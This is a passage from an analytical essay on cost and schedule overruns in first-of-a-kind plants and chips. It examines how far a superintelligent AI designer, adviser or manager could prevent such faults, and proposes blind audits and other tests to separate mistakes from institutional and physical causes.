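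This explains why human engineers miss things, but it would not stop a much faster reasoner. A reasoner a million times faster could check every combination of three features in about 13 minutes, so it could repeat the check after each design change. Speed alone would not be enough to find faults that require many features at once. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten features from 200, and the same reasoner would need more than 400,000 years to check them all. But the faults in the study seem to have been much simpler. The slipping chips involved the shape and firmness of the paste and the place where the legs landed. The profiler's errors involved a film, a laser and the metal underneath.

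A fast reasoner would also have an advantage in diagnosing faults. In one case, users complained that the placer was drifting out of position. The engineer discussed the problem with them by telephone and guessed that they were programming it wrongly, but he couldn't find the fault. When he visited the factory, he immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could easily have checked the screws, but he hadn't asked them to because he assumed that the adhesive would hold. "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data," he told the researchers. A reasoner able to list every possible cause of drift could have sent the users a checklist that included the screws.

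Someone would still have had to carry out the checklist. Engineers could understand only two of the 27 problems without looking at the machine or its output themselves. In another case, an engineer moved between laboratory and factory seven times before she traced a drifting measurement to a worn coupling inside the profiler. She already knew how to take the profiler apart and recognise wear. Better reasoning might have led her to the coupling after one visit instead of several, but a person would still have had to open the profiler.

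### What the sample boards could not reveal

Reasoning about a set of green boards cannot establish that other boards are yellow. Suppose the factory had picked ten boards at random and all ten were green. Even if 26% of its boards were yellow, this would happen about 5% of the time. Analysing the ten boards more closely would not narrow this down, because the missing information is in the boards the factory did not send. If all ten had come from one batch, they would have been even weaker evidence about the rest.

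A designer can often work out which facts are missing, though. One who knows that the camera depends on contrast, and that manufacturers sell boards in several colors, has good reason to ask the factory about color. The factory could have answered in a few minutes. Some useful questions are harder to think of. The placer could not pick up parts with tilted heat sinks, the metal pieces that carry heat away from a chip, and its designers had not known that such parts existed. They might never have thought to ask about tilt, but they could have asked for a sample of every part the factory used.

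The solder mask is different because nobody could have reported the film's future thickness. The designers could still have warned the factory that the profiler depended on the film, and asked it to check with them before changing the film. That would have been an institutional remedy, since it gives the next team a rule to follow. Large projects face the same difficulty when a regulator changes a requirement after the design has begun.

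A short trial in the factory would have revealed most of the facts that already existed. According to the 1995 study, users noticed most of the existing mismatches between machine and factory within a month of installation, while requests for improvements came later. So designers could have learned about yellow boards without predicting them if the company had tried one machine before ordering more. A month's trial of a robot arm is cheap, but an equivalent trial of a reactor would require building the reactor.

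### When laboratory work can replace experience

Learning in a laboratory is much cheaper than learning in a finished factory, but it does not always work. In 1994 Gary Pisano, another management scholar, published a study of how companies worked out the process for manufacturing a new drug. He compared two kinds of drug development and examined whether companies that emphasized laboratory experiments more finished sooner.

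More emphasis on laboratory work was associated with faster development of traditional drugs, which companies make by chemical reactions, but it did not seem to shorten development of the new biotechnology drugs. Pisano's explanation was that chemical manufacturers had deep theoretical and practical knowledge to draw on, while biotechnology processes often depended more on skill and judgment than on established science.

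Theory tells engineers how to apply the results of a small experiment to a large plant. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and the factory's tank is ten times as wide and ten times as tall as the laboratory vessel. The tank holds 1,000 times as much liquid and so produces 1,000 times as much heat, but its walls have only 100 times the area. Each square metre of wall must therefore carry away ten times as much heat. A chemist who has measured the heat in the small vessel can work this out and add cooling to the design before anyone builds the tank.

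Living cells can be harder to scale up. In a large tank, the liquid may mix unevenly, so cells drift in and out of pockets with little oxygen. A well-stirred flask has no such pockets, so experiments in it do not show how the cells would react. If no theory predicts their reaction either, the engineers need a larger tank or a small apparatus that imitates the uneven mixing. But they will think to build the apparatus only if they already suspect that oxygen is the problem.

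Pisano's result is an association, and it has another possible explanation. Teams with unusually difficult biotechnology processes may have done more laboratory work because they were in trouble, which would hide any time the work saved. He also measured how long development took, not what it cost or how many faults appeared in production. Biotechnology was young in 1994, and companies have since had three decades to learn which laboratory results they can trust.

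If his explanation is right, though, whether a fact can be known in advance depends partly on the science of the time, so a fault that has a physical cause in one decade can have a cognitive cause in the next.

### Why chips rarely work the first time

Chip designers have some of the best simulations in engineering. They write a circuit's logic as code, run that code on a simulator and prove some of its properties mathematically before a factory makes anything. If accurate simulation were enough, most new chips would achieve what the industry calls first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version is fit for production. When it isn't, the company has to correct the design and have the chip made again, which is called a respin.

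In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, 5% of respondents working on custom and other integrated circuits reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells chip-design software and runs the survey with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens' *Part 12*, an account of an earlier round, gives 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the previous two decades.

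A change in how the survey recruited people makes the long decline less certain. The survey used industry lists until 2022 and a commercial sample provider from 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, so figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. The fall from 14.4% to 5% came after the change. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* sampled 320 people working on such chips, so 5% is about 16 of them if all answered the question. For a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest fall.

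The sample also had a high share of people who design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, adds that respondents report their own results, that a vendor sponsors the study, and that changes in the mix of projects and the definition of success make it hard to infer causes from the trend.

Still, most of the reported failures do not appear to come from unknown physics. Errors in a chip's logic or function have long been the leading reason for respins. In 2022 these errors came most often from design errors, and respondents also blamed incomplete, incorrect or changing specifications. These causes correspond roughly to the groups in the study of factory machines. A designer who makes a logical mistake already has both the specification and the code. If the specification is incomplete, the designer may be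 able to ask the customer what is missing. If the customer changes it later, the missing fact did not exist when the designer needed it.

The published figures do not show how large each group is. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the software company Synopsys attributes 70% of respins in the 2024 survey to "design errors due to changes in the spec", but then describes the cause as somebody misunderstanding the specification. Careful reading can prevent misunderstandings but not changes to the specification, and the 70% figure does not separate the two.

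Some of the logical errors happen because designers don't have enough time to think. Ashish Darbari, who runs a company that checks chip designs, told the same publication that his staff repeatedly find mishandled errors in the first two or three weeks of a job because the designers had run out of time. He has a service to sell, but Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* also reports that projects using mathematical proof and other advanced methods needed fewer respins, though the companies that use those methods may also be better run in other ways.

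Proof helps because simulation runs into the same problem with combinations that the designers of the factory machines had. A block of circuitry with 100 one-bit memory cells can be in about 10^30 different states. A simulator that tried a billion states every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A proof can cover all the states at once by using what they have in common.

A proof shows only that a design meets the written requirement. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput" while changing a circuit. Throughput could mean one data transfer every clock cycle, or an average rate when data arrive in bursts. If a designer picks the wrong meaning and bases the tests on it, every test will pass. More computing power would not supply the missing fact, which is what the customer wants.

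The hardest cases may involve requirements that nobody has written down. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct, every proof succeeds and the software starts up in emulation, but the finished product fails when its parts interact under real conditions. Separate teams may have checked each part using assumptions they never compared. This is the yellow-board problem inside one company. A reasoner that could see all the teams' work might catch many such conflicts.

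Other failures are closer to physics. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that tuning analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, was a factor in 41% of cases in 2020, almost twice the share in 2018. The problem returned in 2022, but only about 16% of the affected designs used the most advanced manufacturing processes. Those designs should have dominated if unfamiliar materials were the main cause. SemiWiki reports that Harry Foster, who leads the survey, suspects companies are adding more analog circuits to digital chips before they have mature methods for doing so. If he is right, better methods could prevent many of these faults too.

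Artificial intelligence has not yet reversed the decline. In the 2026 survey in Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI or machine learning beyond the trial stage to check designs, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey can't show how the same projects would have done without AI, and its definition of AI includes older optimisation techniques as well as current models.

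The chip industry therefore offers good evidence that some faults discovered only after a product is built could have been found earlier. But it is a poor guide to how often this is true of first-of-a-kind plants. A new chip usually comes from a production line whose behaviour has already been measured on millions of other chips, so its designers face far fewer unmeasured facts than the designers of a new reactor.

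Some chip companies also choose not to look for every fault in advance. According to Schirrmeister, some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and Semiconductor Engineering notes that companies making specialised chips for their own use may budget for them. For these companies, the first silicon is partly a test, and a respin doesn't necessarily mean the project has overrun. Von Hippel and Tyre expected such choices, since designers should spend more on anticipating faults when failures cost more. A reactor's owner can't treat the first plant as a disposable test, so it is worth finding more of the knowable faults beforehand.

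## What a superintelligent designer could remove

A superintelligent designer could probably prevent many of the faults that people overlook, even with no control over lenders, laws or factories. The savings on a first-of-a-kind plant would depend on how many tests its reasoning could replace and whether the people in charge acted on its conclusions.

### The case for large savings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a better reasoner needs fewer experimental results and learns more from each one, though they accept that even the best reasoner must sometimes wait for a result. They make this argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

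Suppose engineers need ten rounds of tests to develop an alloy, and each round takes six months and depends on the one before. The tests take five years in total, so thinking faster between rounds would save almost nothing. A superintelligent designer that learned enough from each round to stop after four would finish in two years. If it also found a test that took only three months, it would finish in one.

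Engineers can sometimes speed up a test. Suppose a seal has to last 40 years at 60°C, and the chemical reaction that hardens it doubles in speed with every 10°C rise. At 120°C the seal ages 64 times as fast, so a test of seven and a half months covers the 40 years. The test is valid only if heat speeds up the damage that would make the seal fail in service and causes no other kind. Engineers need either a good theory or a slower test to establish that.

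A designer can also build something that works whichever way the facts turn out. In the earlier example of a chemical plant whose separator was too small, a designer who knew only that the reactor would convert between 80% and 90% of its raw material could have installed a separator twice the size. The plant would then have made 80 tonnes an hour instead of 40. But a generous margin doesn't always work. Most of the early targets for the National Ignition Facility had large margins in simulation, and the experiments still failed for a decade.

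Sometimes existing data are enough to answer a question. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which astronomers first confirmed with new observations during a 1919 eclipse. The theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse.

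A superintelligent designer might learn more from records of heat and material flows in earlier plants than the companies that own them have, but only if those companies share the records. They usually don't, whereas astronomers had published the measurements of Mercury that Einstein used. Chip companies also keep most of their real designs private, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Records also can't help with a step that nobody has run, because none exist.

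Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This is a good example of intelligent people removing a bottleneck partway through a project. It helped that sequencing repeats the same task an enormous number of times, so researchers could apply each improvement to all the remaining work. A single reactor offers less opportunity for this, because its builder has spent most of the money before it first runs.

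Space probes are closer to reactors, because engineers can rarely repair them after launch. The supplement contrasts them with software, which programmers tend to release early and then fix. The contrast supports the view that careful preparation can replace trial and error, but preparation is expensive. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had to work the first time and went far over budget.

Some questions need no experiment. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends exploratory engineering, the practice of working out from known physics whether a future technology is feasible. In 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket there and that gunpowder could not. According to his equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm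 of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. To gain 9 kilometres a second with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, roughly what hydrogen and oxygen can reach, a rocket must start with e², or about 7.4, times its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 1.5 kilometres a second, a generous figure for gunpowder, it must start with about 400 times its final mass.

Epoch AI wants researchers to make such calculations with explicit assumptions about how many AI workers exist, how fast they think and what equipment they control. It admits that it selected examples that succeeded, and that showing a route exists is easier than predicting when anyone will complete it. Tsiolkovsky's equation couldn't be used to work out what a rocket would cost or whether its pumps would break. Such calculations could stop an owner from paying for a design that can't work, but the designers of Flamanville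 and Vogtle already knew that their reactors were physically possible.

### The case for small savings

Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, argues that engineers are often held back by things other than a lack of intelligence. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, he lists five bottlenecks: deep thinking, routine work, experiments, capital and infrastructure, and the work of verifying results and satisfying regulators. He estimates the effect of AI with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *S*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*). Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation. Even if that part took no time, aviation would progress only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

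Yudkowsky and Soares use the same arithmetic. In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. They differ from Duraisamy over whether the remaining hour can also be shortened. Duraisamy calls his percentages simplistic, and accepts that the bottlenecks affect each other and that more capable AI might change their proportions.

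Design affects how long construction takes. Suppose a new reactor takes four years to design, two to license and six to build. A designer that finished the drawings in a day would cut the total from 12 years to about eight, making the project 1.5 times as fast. If complete drawings also prevented enough rework to shorten construction to four years, the total would fall to about six years, making the project twice as fast, though still far from ten times as fast. A formula that assumes the designer cannot affect construction time would miss this second saving.

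In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously, but within limits set by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. He thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around many of the limits, for example by inventing better instruments or helping to reform the rules. That would probably help later plants more than the first, whose owner has to work with the instruments and rules that already exist.

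Unpredictability may matter less to an engineer than to a scientist. Even a superintelligence could not forecast every swirl of water in a pipe, but a designer only needs to know how large the forces can get. At Olkiluoto in Finland, engineers dealt with unexpected vibration in a pipe by fitting dampers, without having to predict the flow in detail.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* applies the argument to new robot hardware, such as artificial skin and muscles. AI could suggest materials for a robot's skin and decide where to put the sensors, but simulation would be a poor substitute for testing the skin through a month of intense use. The article concludes that very good AI should reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama goes further in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, claiming that no amount of intelligence will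 ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave. That is too strong for engineering, because engineers often need only an approximate answer and a safety margin.

Organisations may also adapt more slowly than technology improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise people who stop at identifying a bottleneck. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether researchers could test drugs faster. The same question applies to American nuclear licensing, which requires builders to get further approval to change a certified design. A superintelligent designer could reduce the number of changes, but only the regulator could decide to review them faster.

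### What current AI systems can do

AI systems can already get more out of experiments than human experts, at least in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, with at least two experts on each. Every participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

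Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can replace experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or received its next result. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the confidence interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, so the improvement may be due to chance.

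These problems were much tidier than starting up a plant, and scoring typically took under ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although this could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. That may be a smaller handicap in plant design, since many first-of-a-kind plants combine familiar parts in a new way.

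Fixing the faults in an innovative process plant typically takes four and a half years. If half of that time went to trials and the rest to waiting for parts and repairs, AI that made the trials 2.3 times as efficient would cut the total to about 3.2 years. This is a guess about a very different kind of work, but it shows why a large gain in experimental skill might save only a year or so.

AI has also begun to design hardware. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and checked Redwood, a chip for running AI models, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. ifeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that engineers found no hardware defects between the simulations and the first run on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that can imitate another design. The tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions of every part.

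*Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) says that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". The FPGA tests Redwood's logic, and errors in logic and function have long been the main reason companies have to remake chips. But it doesn't test the voltages, heat and timing of a manufactured Redwood chip. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed from scratch, has also had only pre-manufacturing tests. Neither design is yet evidence that an AI-designed chip works the first time it is manufactured.

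The evidence that AI speeds up design is stronger. Huxiu reports that AI is cutting chip design from 18–24 months to less than a year, and that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip ready for the factory. Faster design could greatly help a project like Darlington in Ontario, whose owner started building before the detailed drawings were complete. But chip designers can run a design on an FPGA before paying to manufacture it, and reactor designers have nothing comparable.

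Mathematical proof can remove some errors without any trial. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 software libraries in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that people had missed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. Given a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, each proof shows that the program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than any tester could try.

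A designer could use similar methods to prove that every backup safety cable on a plant's drawings is far enough from the others. The proof wouldn't guarantee that electricians install the cables where the drawings show, and at Vogtle, crews put many of them too close together. AI Prospects' *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* notes that even proofs about software guarantee reliability only if the specification is right and the hardware meets its own specification.

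A proof can also rest on a bad assumption. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into formal mathematics the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system defined x as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. An AI could likewise prove that a tank will never burst by assuming that the relief valve always opens, so someone would still have to test the valve.

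Protein design still involves laboratory tests, even though AI is already very capable at it. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) announces a competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. Proteins are small and cheap enough to test in large numbers, so an AI can make thousands of good guesses and keep the ones that work. The same approach could help a plant designer choose between alloys or catalysts, but not between whole reactors, because no one can build thousands of them to compare.

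Nobody knows whether an AI's estimates of cost and time would be less optimistic than people's. In TasteVal, recent models predicted the results of experiments with an error about halfway between that of a simple guess and the lowest that random variation allows. But the models were given earlier results from the same series of experiments, and nothing rewarded them for a low figure. An AI that learned estimating from approved budgets might copy their optimism unless it also had the projects' final costs.

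### Adviser, designer and manager

How much an AI could remove also depends on its authority. An adviser gives forecasts and recommendations that the owner can ignore. A designer also produces the drawings and specifications. A manager can also spend money, choose suppliers and run the site, which goes beyond the definition of a superintelligent designer.

Overruns are measured against the forecast, so an adviser could remove most of the average overrun by forecasting honestly. But the plant would cost just as much unless the forecast changed someone's decision. A sponsor who gains from a low figure can ignore the forecast or ask for another. Even an honest owner may ignore it. Vogtle's managers kept pursuing deadlines that outside engineers had already judged unrealistic. An adviser would probably have more influence if it worked for the lenders or published its forecasts, because the sponsor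 would then have to explain why its own figures differed.

A superintelligent designer could prevent mistakes as well as predict their cost. In the study of two factory machines, better reasoning might have prevented 45% of the surprises, or 68% if the designers had also asked the right questions. Such a designer could also work fast enough to finish the detailed drawings before construction began. But it couldn't stop a technician from cleaning valves with the wrong solvent, as happened on the James Webb telescope. A manager could require someone to check the solvent and postpone a test until the surrounding work was complete.

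Institutional causes are harder to remove with good advice. Fukuyama gives the example of a poor city that lacks clean water. Engineers already know how to build a water system, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs and armed gangs profit from the shortage. A superintelligent adviser might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them. Similarly, a reactor's owner may know that a lender's terms or a political deadline will make the plant more expensive, but be unable to change them.

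A designer can sometimes reduce the costs an institution imposes on a project without changing the institution. A plant with fewer safety-related parts needs less nuclear paperwork, and one that crews can build faster accrues less interest at the same rate. A designer could also rearrange work around a slow item. For example, if crews have to build a core catcher before the containment above it, the designer might look for other buildings they could work on in the meantime.

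A manager could also choose better contracts and suppliers, but would still face the same laws and interest rates. The wide cost gap between the better and the median American nuclear projects of 1987 suggests that management can greatly affect cost. In the comparison between countries, local conditions accounted for at most about a quarter of the final cost, but a manager might also change contracts and deadlines that are common to every country.

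Managing people may also be harder to learn than designing machines. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI can't become good at most tasks without practice, and that for many tasks the necessary data don't exist until someone tries them. Reed's example is preparing for a complex board game for weeks and finding his plan useless within minutes because the other players did things he didn't expect. Similarly, a supplier may not know in advance how it will react to a new contract. This is a reason to expect an AI to start as a better designer than manager, but it could learn from each negotiation as human managers do.

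A designer has to choose between novelty and avoiding physical causes of failure. Replacing an unproven step with a proven one avoids the loss of output that RAND found in process plants, but it also gives up the benefit the new step was meant to provide. For example, Westinghouse could have used conventional pumps instead of large sealed ones in its AP1000 reactor, but conventional pumps have shaft seals that can leak.

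If the new step stays, someone has to test it. A better designer could work out which facts matter and the cheapest way to test for them, such as running the AP1000's pumps on a test stand earlier. But a designer can't run a test that the owner won't pay for, such as the cancelled trial of the pipes that later leaked. A manager could have kept that trial in the budget. Some faults would still appear late, such as the broken springs in Taishan's fuel.

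### An illustrative ledger

The table estimates how much of the excess cost from each kind of cause an AI might remove from an imaginary first-of-a-kind plant that keeps all its new steps. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast, and they aren't shares of the overrun. An honest forecast could remove most of the overrun if the owner adopted it. The percentages for different causes shouldn't be added.

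The calculation assumes the following:

- Half the loss from cognitive causes comes from errors in the design and half from errors by crews and suppliers.
- Interest makes up half the loss from institutional causes, contracts and suppliers a quarter, and rules the remaining quarter, which no role can reduce.
- Half the cost of fixing physical faults at start-up goes on trials.
- A designer can also advise, and a manager can also design.

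| Cause | Role | Low | High | Assumption behind the low figure | Assumption behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Adviser | 0% | 25% | The owner ignores the advice. | The owner waits for finished drawings, which prevents half the loss from design errors. |
| Cognitive | Designer | 33% | 50% | The AI prevents two-thirds of the loss from design errors, because it already has the relevant facts. The factory machines had the same proportion among their knowable faults. | People answer all its questions, so it prevents every knowable design error. |
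| Cognitive | Manager | 33% | 75% | Crews and suppliers make as many mistakes as before. | Realistic schedules and prompt inspections also halve the loss from those mistakes. |
| Institutional | Adviser | 0% | 13% | The owner understands the obstacles but can't or won't remove them. | The owner changes contracts and suppliers, which halves the loss from them. |
| Institutional | Designer | 0% | 41% | The plant takes just as long to build. | As for the adviser, and crews build the plant in five years instead of ten, which removes 56% of the interest at a rate of 7%. |
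| Institutional | Manager | 6% | 53% | The AI removes a quarter of the loss from contracts and suppliers. | It removes all of that loss, and crews build the plant in five years. |
| Physical | Adviser | 0% | 40% | The owner pays for no early tests. | Early tests reveal half the faults at a fifth of the usual cost. |
| Physical | Designer | 0% | 50% | The owner pays for no early tests, and spare capacity doesn't help. | As for the adviser, and spare capacity absorbs a fifth of the other faults at little cost. |
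| Physical | Manager | 7% | 61% | No early test is possible, and start-up needs 13% fewer trials, from the low end of the TasteVal interval. | As for the designer, and start-up needs 57% fewer trials, from TasteVal's main result. |

The most doubtful assumption is that a better design could halve the construction time, because every recent EPR and AP1000 project ran years late. Without that assumption, the designer's high figure for institutional causes falls from 41% to 13%, and the manager's falls from 53% to 25%.

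## Tests that would separate the three explanations

Most of the percentages in that ledger are assumptions, and collecting more overrun totals would not turn them into measurements. Suppose three reactors each run $5 billion over budget. At the first, the estimator left out the cooling tunnels; at the second, lenders raised their rates; at the third, a new type of pump broke during testing. Reference class forecasting would predict all three overruns equally well because, as the National Infrastructure Commission (2020) points out, it captures even influences that nobody has identified.

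Separating the causes requires evidence about individual faults, or about what happens when one condition changes. Five tests could provide it.

| Test | If mistakes dominate | If institutions dominate | If physical surprises dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit of old documents | Auditors list most of the faults. | Auditors list the faults, but much of the cost came from elsewhere, such as late rules or expensive loans. | Even excellent auditors miss most of the faults. |
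| Sealed forecasts | Independent forecasts beat the owner's, and the faults they name occur. | The named problems that occur are mostly shortages, disputes and rule changes. | Forecasts of the total may be right, but the named faults are mostly wrong. |
| Matched builds | Changing an institution has little effect on cost. | Changing an institution has a large effect on cost. | The same faults appear in every version. |
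| First articles designed by AI | AI designs have far fewer faults than human ones. | AI designs have fewer faults, but cost and time barely fall. | AI designs have about as many faults. |
| Fault register | Someone had the fact before the owner set the budget. | People knew, but rules, money or contracts kept them from acting. | Nobody had the fact until a test or start-up. |

Matched builds are the only direct test of institutional causes, but they are poor at distinguishing a mistake from a physical surprise, which the other four tests do better.

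### A blind audit of old documents

The auditor, either an AI or a panel of engineers, receives only documents that existed when the owner approved the budget, such as drawings, test reports and contracts. The auditor then ranks the faults it expects, giving the component, mechanism and consequence of each. Separate judges compare the list with the plant's records.

In the study of two factory machines, designers already had the relevant fact in 45% of the surprises. If plants are like those machines, an excellent auditor should catch about 45% of the faults. If nearly all faults are oversights, the auditor might catch 90%. With 30 recorded faults, that would be 13 or 14 caught in the first case and 27 in the second. The standard error of the lower rate is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points, so the two predictions are about five standard errors apart.

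Faults at the same plant are not independent, however, because one bad habit can cause several. Suppose the 30 faults come from three plants with ten each, and faults at the same plant have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The gap between 45% and 90% shrinks to three standard errors, which is still enough to tell them apart.

A second auditor could also question an archivist, who would answer from records of the time. In the factory study, allowing these questions would have raised the share of preventable surprises from 45% to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a study would need roughly 100 faults from ten plants.

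If auditors catch 90% of the faults, most of the faults were knowable. A catch rate of 45% is harder to interpret, because either the facts needed to catch the rest did not exist yet or the auditors weren't good enough. Researchers could repeat the audit as better AI systems appear. If the catch rate stopped rising, that would suggest that most of the remaining faults were physical.

### Long lists, hindsight and leaked answers

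An auditor can avoid missing any problem by listing every possible risk or by giving vague warnings. OPG expected the scope at Darlington to evolve, for example, which would match almost any later design change. ENR reported that a forecasting tool from the consultancy Faithful and Gould had predicted 80% of the risks that emerged on a major project, but it didn't report how many other risks the tool had listed.

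One safeguard is to limit the list to, say, 50 items and have the judges also compare it with the faults of a different plant. If the list matches 24 of 30 faults at its own plant and 20 of 30 at the other, most of its matches come from warnings that would fit any plant.

Hindsight can influence both the auditors and whoever chooses the documents. Bernstein (2016) notes that people find it hard to set aside what they know when they try to reason as if they didn't know it. The human auditors should therefore be engineers who have never heard of the plant. Someone who doesn't know what went wrong should choose the documents, since an archivist who knows that a weld failed may include the welding file and leave out ten others. The test should also include some plants that started up smoothly, so that the auditors can't assume every plant had serious trouble.

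An AI auditor may have read about the outcome during training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers' stated cutoff dates for training data and search engines' date filters are both unreliable, which makes it hard to limit an AI to old information. When they searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute still featured prominently, probably because it became famous during the pandemic.

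The usual check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after training had ended. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which auditors would normally take as a sign of memorisation. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, so it predicts those months better.

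Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the results. Suppose a model without leaked information gives a 40% chance to a fault that did occur. Its squared error, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is 0.6², or 0.36. If a half-remembered news story raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, the error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the reduction that knowing the answer would give.

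Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes, or looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff date. Researchers have begun to build models with reliable cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve, each trained on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. He, Lv and colleagues built a similar family in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) and treat its accuracy as a conservative lower bound. But the *DatedGPT* models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems, so they would probably be bad at auditing a reactor.

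Using plants whose records have never been public seems more practical. RAND's study of process plants shows that some companies will share such records in confidence. A company could also run the audit privately on its own past projects and publish only the scores.

### Hazard studies and premortems

Chemical companies already hold hazard and operability studies, in which a team goes through a plant's drawings and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure in each part departed from the design. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) came close to a blind audit by repeating its analysis during design, construction and operation. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) also followed a chemical plant through construction and operation, to examine how complete a hazard analysis was. Stevens (1992) compared the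 risks that such studies had identified at storage facilities with published records of large losses over 33 years.

These methods are designed to find dangers, but many costly faults only reduce output. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, also concluded that the standard methods do not guarantee a complete list of hazards. According to Teikari, a newer method based on control theory has found faults in some systems that the traditional methods overlooked, so a fault that one panel misses may still have been knowable. Software might be more thorough, but Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, reports that automated hazard studies, first developed in the 1970s, had still not replaced the expensive manual ones.

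In a premortem, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in *The premortem* in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu epidemic lockdown. Imagining failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did. Lower confidence might lead planners to set aside a larger contingency, but it does not show that the students had found the plan's real weaknesses.

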